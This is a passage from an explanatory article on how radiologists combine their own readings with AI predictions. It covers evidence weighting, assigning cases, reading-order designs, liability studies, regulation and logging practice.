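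In the last row, a prediction that would suggest the condition by itself counts against it once the reader has seen the image. Suppose the reader has seen a shadow for which the AI normally gives a probability of 60%. If the AI gives this one only 41%, it rates the shadow as less suspicious than usual, so the reader should become less worried. But 41% is still well above 15%, the share of patients who have the condition, so a reader who treats the prediction as separate evidence becomes more worried.

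These errors can change what happens to the patient. Judging by their recommendations, the typical radiologist considered an unnecessary follow-up about half as bad as a missed condition. Someone with those priorities should recommend follow-up when the probability is above one in three. The reader in the example would not have recommended it at 30%, but does at 39%. In the last two rows, seeing the AI's result has therefore led the reader to change a right decision to a wrong one.

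Reading the image first doesn't solve this problem, because a radiologist who has recorded "30%" still has to judge how much of the AI's prediction comes from the same shadow. If recording an opinion makes the radiologist more attached to it, *b* may fall further. That helps when the AI's prediction is based on what the radiologist already saw, but hurts when the AI has detected something new.

### The weights radiologists used

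To estimate *b* and *d*, the researchers needed cases that the same radiologist had read both with and without AI, so they used only the second and third designs. They used the reference answers to estimate how likely each condition was, given both opinions, and compared this with what the radiologist reported. The formula fit best when *b* was 0.26, *d* was 0.87 and radiologists were assumed to ignore the overlap. A *b* of 0.26 means that radiologists treated a likelihood ratio of 4 as if it were about 1.4.

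Under-weighting alone could not explain why the AI sometimes did harm. If *d* is 1 and readers account correctly for the overlap, a low *b* only makes them move too little in the right direction, so any decision they change is one that someone who weighed the evidence perfectly would also change. But ignoring the overlap can move readers too far or in the wrong direction. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) similarly finds, in theory, that an informative AI result can make decisions worse when people misjudge how far it depends on the same information as their own opinion.

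Radiologists showed this pattern when the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%. Those who saw the prediction gave higher probabilities on average than those who did not, although the correct combination would have been lower. The researchers also sorted the radiologists' assessments by what the formula predicts for a reader who ignores the overlap.

| Effect predicted if readers ignore the overlap | Share of assessments | Observed change in error with AI |
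|---|---|---|
| AI helps (right direction, not too far) | 24.7% | −11.1 points |
| Unclear (right direction, possibly too far) | 53.8% | +3.3 points |
| AI harms (wrong direction) | 21.5% | +4.3 points |

The three changes, weighted by their shares, add up to almost exactly zero, which would explain why the AI made no difference on average. The groups depend partly on the radiologists' unaided answers, so regression to the mean may have exaggerated some of the differences.

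The evidence for under-weighting is less firm. A condition may be present as often when one radiologist says "20%" as when another says "40%". When the researchers first converted each radiologist's unaided answers into the rates at which the conditions were present, *b* rose to 0.59 and *d* fell to 0.62. The two weights are then almost equal, so much of the apparent neglect of the AI may come from how radiologists use the slider. The version in which radiologists ignore the overlap still fitted better than the alternatives. The researchers registered the main comparisons before the experiment but had not planned this part of the analysis.

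### Why most cases would go to one reader

If radiologists combine the AI's opinion with their own this badly, it may be better to give each case to either the radiologist or the AI. For each AI prediction, Agarwal and colleagues calculated whether it was best to assign the case to the AI alone, the radiologist alone or the radiologist with AI. They set the cost of a radiologist's time at $10 per case and varied the cost of a missed diagnosis.

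When a missed diagnosis costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case alone, because a radiologist's time costs more than the errors it would prevent. As the cost of a missed diagnosis rises, radiologists take over up to about half of the cases of possible airspace opacity, and they should read most of those without seeing the AI's prediction. If radiologists combined the evidence perfectly, the AI would still decide 21% of cases alone even when a missed diagnosis cost $10,000, but radiologists would read most of the others with the AI's prediction.

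Joint reading does badly because, for almost any prediction the AI makes, either the radiologist or the AI would do better alone. When the AI is confident that a condition is absent, seeing the prediction helps the radiologist, but the AI alone is even more accurate. When the AI is unsure, the radiologist does better without it. Seeing the prediction also doesn't save the radiologist any time. The best way of assigning cases would reduce errors and save about $5 per case in radiologists' time, compared with having a radiologist read every X-ray unaided.

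The plan is a form of AI sorting but goes further than MASAI and PRAIM, in which radiologists still read every mammogram. It also handles one condition at a time. A real X-ray may show a clearly normal heart but doubtful lungs, so a radiologist would have to look at it anyway. As in MASAI, radiologists could guess the AI's opinion from which cases they received, and the researchers acknowledge that this may change how radiologists read.

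*OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) trains a program on the data from the first design to choose one of the same three options for each X-ray. The paper tests the program on 65 X-rays that were not in the training data. The scores below exclude the cost of radiologists' time, and a perfect score is 1.

| | AI alone | Radiologist with AI | Program's choice for each X-ray |
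|---|---|---|---|
| Airspace opacity | 0.697 | 0.771 | 0.795 |
| Heart and surrounding area | 0.768 | 0.743 | 0.768 |

If a hospital had to use one option for every X-ray and radiologists' time were free, the radiologist with AI would be the best choice, judging by the training cases. This doesn't contradict Agarwal and colleagues, who were looking for the best option for each case, not one rule for all of them. The results support choosing by case and show that the best choice can differ from one condition to another. As Gao and colleagues raised the cost of radiologists' time, the AI alone became the best single option.

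*Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (2026) also finds, in the same data, that seeing the AI's prediction helps radiologists in some cases but not in others. It describes the dataset, Collab-CXR, as the only suitable public one. Both reanalyses use the same 324 X-rays and the same AI as the original paper, so their agreement with it is not independent confirmation.

### Who benefits from the AI

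A hospital might want to show the AI's predictions only to radiologists who use them well. Yu and colleagues looked for a way to identify these radiologists by studying 140 of the radiologists across 15 conditions. With AI, one radiologist's average error rose by 1.3 points on a scale of 0 to 100, while another's fell by 1.4. Without AI, average errors across the group ranged from about 6 to 14 points, so changes of this size could noticeably alter how a radiologist compares with colleagues.

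Years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools did not predict who would benefit. The beginners who were easier to mislead in the experiments with planted errors were often still in training, whereas the participants here had a median of six years' experience.

Radiologists' skill at reading without AI was no better at predicting how much they would benefit from it. When Yu and colleagues measured skill on one set of X-rays and the benefit of AI on another, the link was not statistically significant. Weaker radiologists had seemed to benefit more when both were measured on the same X-rays, but this was regression to the mean again. Someone who happens to do badly on a set of X-rays will usually do better on the same set next time, and that improvement can be mistaken for a benefit of AI.

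Radiologists did benefit more when the AI's prediction for the particular case was close to the truth, both across all conditions together and for half of the individual ones. A hospital can't know in advance how accurate the prediction for a new patient will be, but it can find out which conditions its software handles badly and stop displaying predictions for them.

### Would a better AI or more practice help?

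CheXpert dates from 2019 and examined images reduced to 320 by 320 pixels. It was not especially good at detecting some conditions, such as a collapsed lung, where it outperformed only 43% of the radiologists. A more accurate AI would give fewer intermediate predictions, which were the ones that did harm. But radiologists might still count the same evidence twice, and the overlap would grow if the AI detected more of what they see. The form of the output may also matter, because a mark on the image would at least show radiologists whether the AI had used the same shadow they had.

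Critics can also object that the reference answers are only the opinions of five experts. The claim that the AI outperformed most radiologists depends heavily on whose opinions are used. When the researchers used the consensus of the participants' own unaided readings as the reference, the AI was better than only 43% to 48% of participants, down from 78%. For about 30% of the assessments, the experts' average was too close to 50% to be confident which side it was on. On cases where the experts were clear, the AI was better than 61% of participants.

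The finding that the AI did not help on average holds up better. Under the alternative definitions, its effect ranged from a 0.6-point reduction in error to a 1.9-point increase. The largest increase came from comparing radiologists with the consensus of participants who had seen only the X-ray, and anyone who moves towards the AI naturally scores worse by that standard. The harm from middling predictions also remained when the researchers excluded cases on which the experts were unclear.

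The radiologists had little practice with the tool. They read about its accuracy, looked at 50 example X-rays with its predictions and answered comprehension questions. In the first design, they then used it on only 30 cases. But the Vietnamese radiologists, who did 120 readings with AI over four sessions, benefited no more from it in the last session than in the first. Lack of effort is an unlikely explanation for the results, because the chance of a $120 bonus for accuracy made no significant difference.

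Two years of daily use might change how radiologists use AI more than four sessions do. In the American hospitals that introduced AI for blood clots in the lungs, radiologists rejected far fewer of its alerts after the first year. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues contrast this with the under-weighting of the AI's opinion in the chest X-ray experiment. Accepting more alerts corrects the under-weighting, but it doesn't stop radiologists from counting the same evidence twice. For that, they would have to learn when the AI's opinion adds new information, and they would probably need to find out afterwards whether they or the AI had been right.

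## Choices in designing a reading workflow

A department can choose a middle option between showing every AI result immediately and hiding each result until the radiologist has read the whole image. The software can wait until the radiologist has answered a single question, show its result only in some cases, or add a warning about how reliable the result is. Researchers have tested a few of these designs with radiologists and others only by computer, on stored cases.

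### Locking the provisional read

In the strictest design, the software locks the radiologist's provisional read before showing the AI result and records any later change as a revision. The veterinary and ultrasound experiments tested much the same sequence, but neither found it more accurate than showing the AI result from the start.

The main drawback of second reading is the extra time, which was 73 seconds per scan compared with concurrent reading in the Taiwanese lung study. People also tend to dislike such cognitive forcing. A department could save time by having radiologists lock in less before they see the AI's output. For a head CT, the radiologist might commit only to "bleeding" or "no bleeding" and then write the rest of the report with the AI's marks on the screen. Or the software could require a provisional read on a random tenth of cases, which would still show how well each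 radiologist reads unaided. The software would have to select the cases, because radiologists may pick the easy ones. There is no direct evidence yet for either option.

### Showing the AI only when it disagrees

Once the radiologist's opinion is locked, the software can compare it with the AI's and show nothing if the two agree. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang argue for this in *The Value of AI Advice* (2024). They point out that advice can improve a decision only by contradicting it, and that experts spend a lot of time resolving contradictions, so each one should be worth the interruption.

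The one-way safety net in PRAIM prompts radiologists to look again only at mammograms they have called normal. A two-way version would also prompt them to reconsider findings that the AI doesn't support. That would prevent some false alarms, but radiologists would probably dismiss some real cancers too.

Showing the AI's result only when it disagrees with the radiologist saves the time of reviewing results that agree. But a radiologist who sees no result still knows that the AI agrees, and may become more confident in a mistake that both have made.

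*Collaborative Integration of AI and Human Expertise to Improve Detection* (Awasthi, Le and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called CoRaX that applies the same idea to finished reports. The system takes a chest X-ray, the radiologist's report and a recording of where the radiologist looked. One program reduces the report to a list of findings, and a neural network makes its own list from the image. If the network lists a finding that the report leaves out, another part of the system uses the eye recording to estimate where that finding is and refers the radiologist back to that area.

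The researchers tested CoRaX on 271 stored readings containing 332 abnormalities of five kinds, without any radiologist using it. They imitated oversights by deleting findings from the reports, once at random and once by choosing findings originally labeled "uncertain".

| | Random deletions | Uncertain findings deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Findings deleted | 93 | 146 |
| Deleted findings that CoRaX pointed out | 71 (76%) | 115 (79%) |
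| Wrong referrals | 9 of 80 | 10 of 125 |

The paper's summary gives 21.3% for the first test because it divides the 71 by all 332 abnormalities, including those still in the reports. The 76% is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 45% to 100%.

The researchers simulated missed abnormalities by deleting findings from radiologists' reports, which is a poor imitation of real misses. The radiologists had found these abnormalities, so their eyes had probably rested on them. A radiologist who misses an abnormality may never have looked at it, and CoRaX would then have less gaze data to use. The researchers also assumed that radiologists would reject every wrong referral, but in practice they accept some false marks. To use CoRaX, a hospital would need eye trackers at its workstations, and radiologists might object to a permanent record of where they looked.

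### Holding back advice that is unlikely to help

Wolczynski and colleagues go further and would also withhold some disagreements. Their system estimates how likely the AI is to be right, how likely this particular expert is to accept its advice, and what the interruption costs. In simplified form, if a radiologist has called an image normal and the AI disagrees, the expected gain from showing its result is

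*a* × [*q* × *G* − (1 − *q*) × *H*] − *c*,

where *a* is the chance that the radiologist accepts the advice, *q* the chance that the AI is right, *G* the benefit of catching a missed condition, *H* the harm of an unnecessary follow-up and *c* the cost of the radiologist's time. This assumes that the radiologist is as likely to accept wrong advice as right advice.

Suppose *G* is 2 and *H* is 1, close to the priorities of the typical radiologist in the chest X-ray experiment, and *c* is 0.1. If the radiologist accepts half of such advice, the software should show its result only when *q* is above 40%. If the radiologist accepts a fifth, *q* must be above 50%, because more of the interruptions leave the radiologist's reading unchanged. The software could therefore show its result to one radiologist but not to another reading the same X-ray, which a hospital might find hard to explain to a patient.

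Wolczynski and colleagues tested their method on real datasets but simulated the experts. The simulated experts did better with selective advice than with conventional advice, and the method did not make their decisions worse where the AI could not improve them. A hospital that wanted to try the method would first have to collect provisional reads, confidence ratings and revisions from each radiologist.

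A simpler rule would hide only the AI's uncertain predictions, which made radiologists less accurate in the chest X-ray experiment. The screen should then distinguish "no AI prediction shown" from "nothing found". Otherwise, radiologists may take a hidden prediction as a sign that the image is normal.

### Showing how sure the AI is

Software can also display a doubtful result with a warning. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes such a design for mammograms, which Manisha Bahl of Harvard and her colleagues presented at RSNA's 2026 conference. The design sorts AI results into three zones: reliable positives, reliable negatives, and cases in which radiologists should rely on their own judgement.

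| | Unaided | Standard AI | AI with zones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 61.7% | 73.3% | 95% |
| Negative calls that were correct | 66.4% | 71.1% | 94.6% |

Hall's summary gives the last sensitivity as 93%. A third of the unaided negative calls were wrong, compared with about 2 in 980 in Swedish screening, so the test set must have contained a very high share of cancers. Specificity and the area under the ROC curve did not differ significantly between the three conditions. Readers with the zones may therefore have become more willing to call a mammogram abnormal, without getting better at telling cancers from harmless changes. Bahl called for larger reader studies and for tests in more varied screening populations.

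A workflow can also use zones to decide who reads a case, with the AI clearing one group of mammograms, calling another abnormal, and leaving the rest to radiologists. *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (2026) models this on stored mammography data, accounting for how closely the AI's scores follow the radiologists'. In the models, this sorting can improve on radiologists alone even if the AI is no better than they are. The gain is larger if the AI is much better, but then the AI alone may do at least as well as any combination.

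The form of the display makes a modest difference. *Methods of Visualizing the Results of an Artificial-Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Detection System* (Hong, Hwang and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways of showing the same AI's results to five trainees, who read 249 chest X-rays with each. One display outlined each suspicious area and printed the AI's confidence as a number, another coloured the area from blue to red as confidence rose, and the third did both. Sensitivity was 68.2% with the outline, 70.3% with the colours and 71.5% with both, but only the difference between the outline and the combination was statistically significant. Specificity stayed at about 89%. The AI alone had a sensitivity of 84.6%, so the trainees rejected many correct marks with every display. They also found the combined display the most tiring to look at.

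### Boxes, and results that stay on file

Radiologists may also read differently depending on what will happen to the AI's result afterward. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) asked six radiologists to read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, at least a month apart, and say whether each patient needed a CT scan. Half of the patients had lung cancer.

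The first session had no AI. In the other three, the word "Normal" or "Abnormal" appeared with the image. The radiologists believed that these results came from AI, but the researchers had invented them and made 12 of the 90 wrong. In one session, the researchers said that the results would stay in the patient's file, and in another that the results would be deleted. In the last session, they again said that the results would stay on file, but a box also outlined the suspicious area on every X-ray labelled "Abnormal". One radiologist detected the deception, so the analysis covered only the other five.

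| X-rays with a wrong AI result | No AI | AI kept on file | AI deleted | AI kept, with box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed (4 X-rays labelled "Normal") | 2.7% | 33.0% | 26.7% | 20.7% |
| Unnecessary CT scans recommended (8 labelled "Abnormal") | 51.4% | 86.0% | 80.5% | 80.5% |

Wrong AI results made the radiologists much less accurate in every session. When the AI was right, they were more accurate with it than without it.

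Both remedies helped a little. Radiologists who expected the researchers to delete the results recommended fewer unnecessary scans, and those who saw boxes missed fewer cancers. Each remedy's effect on the other outcome could be due to chance. Bernstein and colleagues think radiologists feel safer agreeing with the AI if a record of any disagreement will be kept.

These gaps amount to very few readings. Five radiologists each read four X-rays, giving 20 readings, so the fall from 33.0% to 20.7% means two or three fewer missed cancers. The reason for the fall is also unclear, because X-rays labelled "Normal" had no boxes. The researchers suggest that boxes on other X-rays saved effort, which the radiologists could then spend on the unmarked ones. But the session with boxes always came last, when the radiologists were seeing the X-rays for the fourth time.

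Hospitals may not be free to delete the AI's results. *Radiologist burnout* notes that some institutions keep them permanently on the stored images. Deletion would also destroy the evidence a department needs to judge whether the AI helps.

### Disagreeing with the AI in court

Radiologists have some reason to worry about the record. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment, also led by Michael Bernstein, in which more than 1,300 members of the public judged a radiologist accused of missing an abnormality. The table shows how often participants sided with the patient in one of the two invented cases, which concerned bleeding in the brain.

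| What participants learned | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | just over 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed it, and participants knew how often its negative results were wrong | about 33% |
| AI found the bleed | nearly 75% |

A radiologist who overrules a correct AI mark may be worse off in court than one who never had the AI. Bernstein believes that people often assume AI is always right, and that learning its error rate makes them more sympathetic to the radiologist. Hospitals could prepare for such cases by recording the error rates of each software version they use. However, the study participants gave individual verdicts on short descriptions, whereas a real jury hears experts from both sides and deliberates.

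Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, asked a similar question about a chemotherapy dose. They told 1,202 American adults that a patient was harmed after a doctor accepted or rejected an AI's recommendation. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how reasonable the doctor's decision was.

| Dose the doctor gave | AI had recommended it | AI had recommended the other dose |
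|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Non-standard | 5.16 | 4.74 |

Either dose seemed 0.42 points more reasonable if the AI had recommended it. The same study included 248 German physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. These physicians also thought it more reasonable to accept an AI's recommendation of the standard dose than to reject it. The study was about an oncologist choosing a dose rather than a radiologist searching an image, but it suggests that radiologists would still face pressure to agree with the AI in a system without juries.

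This evidence doesn't settle which order is legally safer, because neither experiment varied the order. A stored provisional read could help a radiologist by proving that they considered the image independently, but it could also hurt them if it shows that they wrote "normal", saw the AI correctly mark an abnormality, and wrote "normal" again.

Radiologists may worry less about disagreeing with an AI as they get used to it. In *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software*, radiologists in Britain's National Health Service were at first slightly wary of disagreeing with a program that prioritised chest X-rays. They soon became comfortable overriding it, and pointed out that they could see the patient's history and earlier images, which the program did not use.

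### Arbitration without knowing who said what

When a radiologist and the AI disagree, a department can send the case to a third reader instead of asking the radiologist to judge the disagreement. If the third reader knows which opinion is the AI's, they may favour it as the more advanced or discount it because the AI raises so many false alarms. Blind arbitration hides the source of each opinion. The third reader sees two opinions, such as "suspicious, upper left" and "normal", and decides which the image supports.

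None of the studies described here has tested this. The closest evidence is the double-reading experiment, in which second readers were more critical of the first opinion when they knew it was the AI's, perhaps partly because they had learned its usual errors. Blinding the arbiter would remove the prejudice against the AI, but would also prevent the arbiter from using knowledge of those errors.

The blinding would also be hard to maintain because software draws neater outlines than people do and attaches scores. A program would have to present both opinions in the same style. The biggest drawback is that the method takes a third reader's time, so it is practical mainly for screening programmes that already hold consensus conferences.

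### What regulators fix

In the United States, a device's instructions specify when the radiologist should see its results, and its manufacturer must test it that way. Under binding rules, manufacturers of software that marks possible abnormalities must show that it improves readers' performance when readers follow the instructions for use. The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), a nonbinding guide to testing such software, lists the timing of the marks ("concurrent or second read"), their number and their appearance among the factors that can affect the results.

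If a manufacturer has tested its software only as a second reader, the results don't show what happens when the marks appear from the start. Likewise, tests of concurrent software don't show what happens when a hospital hides every result that agrees with the radiologist. Before changing the reading order, a department should check which order the software's instructions describe. The FDA guidance does not cover software that only sorts urgent cases, which belongs to a separate class of device.

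Under Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, the people overseeing a high-risk AI system should be able to stay aware of automation bias. The article doesn't specify whether the radiologist or the AI should read first.

### A screening programme and a night emergency service

The best design depends on how common the disease is, how quickly someone must decide and what a miss would cost. Suppose a breast screening programme with two readers and an emergency service with one radiologist on duty at night each use an AI that marks 90% of images with disease and 10% of those without it. Each reader finds 90% of the disease and clears 95% of healthy patients, and their errors are independent of the AI's. Seven in 1,000 mammograms show cancer, and 150 in 1,000 emergency head CTs show bleeding. (Apart from the prevalence of cancer, these figures are invented.)

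| Per 1,000 images | Screening | Emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Disease that one reader missed and the AI marked | 0.6 | 13.5 |
| Healthy patients whom the reader cleared and the AI marked | 94 | 81 |
| Chance that such a mark is right | 1 in 150 | 1 in 7 |

If readers saw the AI's mark on any image they had called normal, they would look again at about 95 of every 1,000 images in either service. If each second look took a minute, finding one extra cancer would take two and a half hours of a reader's time in the screening programme, and finding one extra bleed would take seven minutes in the emergency service.

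The screening programme should therefore set a much higher threshold for interrupting its readers, as PRAIM did, or send high-scoring cases straight to the consensus conference. Women can wait a few days for the result, so the programme has time for independent reads and blind arbitration. It could also use the AI to remove a reading from low-risk mammograms. The MASAI results support this, and according to HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026), the trial's AI group also had fewer large interval cancers (38 compared with 48).

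A radiologist working alone at night has no colleague to settle disagreements with the AI, and a patient with a missed bleed may die before morning. The AI should therefore move suspicious scans to the top of the list. Their position tells the radiologist which ones it flagged, but diagnosing a bleed early matters more than keeping the reading independent. The radiologist can still record "bleeding" or "no bleeding" before seeing the AI's marks, which adds only a few seconds, and the software should then immediately show every disagreement. In the morning, a colleague can check the marks that the night radiologist dismissed.

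This plan works only if the AI's result arrives in time. In the American hospitals that used AI to detect blood clots in the lungs, the typical radiologist received nearly all of the alerts after opening the scan. A service with that delay gains nothing from sorting, but it can collect provisional reads with little extra effort, because the radiologist is already reading alone and the software only has to require an answer before it displays the alert.

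### What to log

To find out whether its reading order works, a hospital has to store the provisional read, the AI result, the final report, and a record of what the screen displayed and when. The display record is needed because, under selective designs, the AI may have produced a result that no one saw. The log should also include the software version and its threshold, since an update can change how often the AI is right. When radiologists override the AI, a one-click reason such as "old scar" or "image artefact" would help the department find the AI marks that waste radiologists' time.

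The log is of little use without later outcomes. A reported abnormality leads to more tests, so a false alarm is usually discovered within weeks. But if everyone clears the patient, a missed cancer may not be found until two years later, at another hospital. Departments that count only the outcomes they hear about will therefore underestimate misses, especially those made by both the radiologist and the AI. They can correct for this by matching their records with a cancer registry or later admissions, and by having someone re-read a random sample of images that both called normal.

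A department could also compare two reading orders by having the software assign each case to one at random. But the cases that reveal a difference may be rare. At the rates in the table, an emergency service that reads 20 head CTs a night would collect about 100 bleeds a year that the radiologist missed and the AI marked. A screening unit that reads 20,000 mammograms a year would collect about 13 such cancers. If the screening unit's readers accepted 80% of those marks under one order and 60% under the other, a year under each would show a difference of two or three cancers. That could easily be chance, so screening units would have to pool their logs over several years.

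Keeping a log may lead radiologists to follow more false alarms, as keeping the AI's results on file did in the study by Bernstein and colleagues. A hospital could store the log in a separate quality database and tell its radiologists that it does, but local law will determine whether a court could still demand the log.
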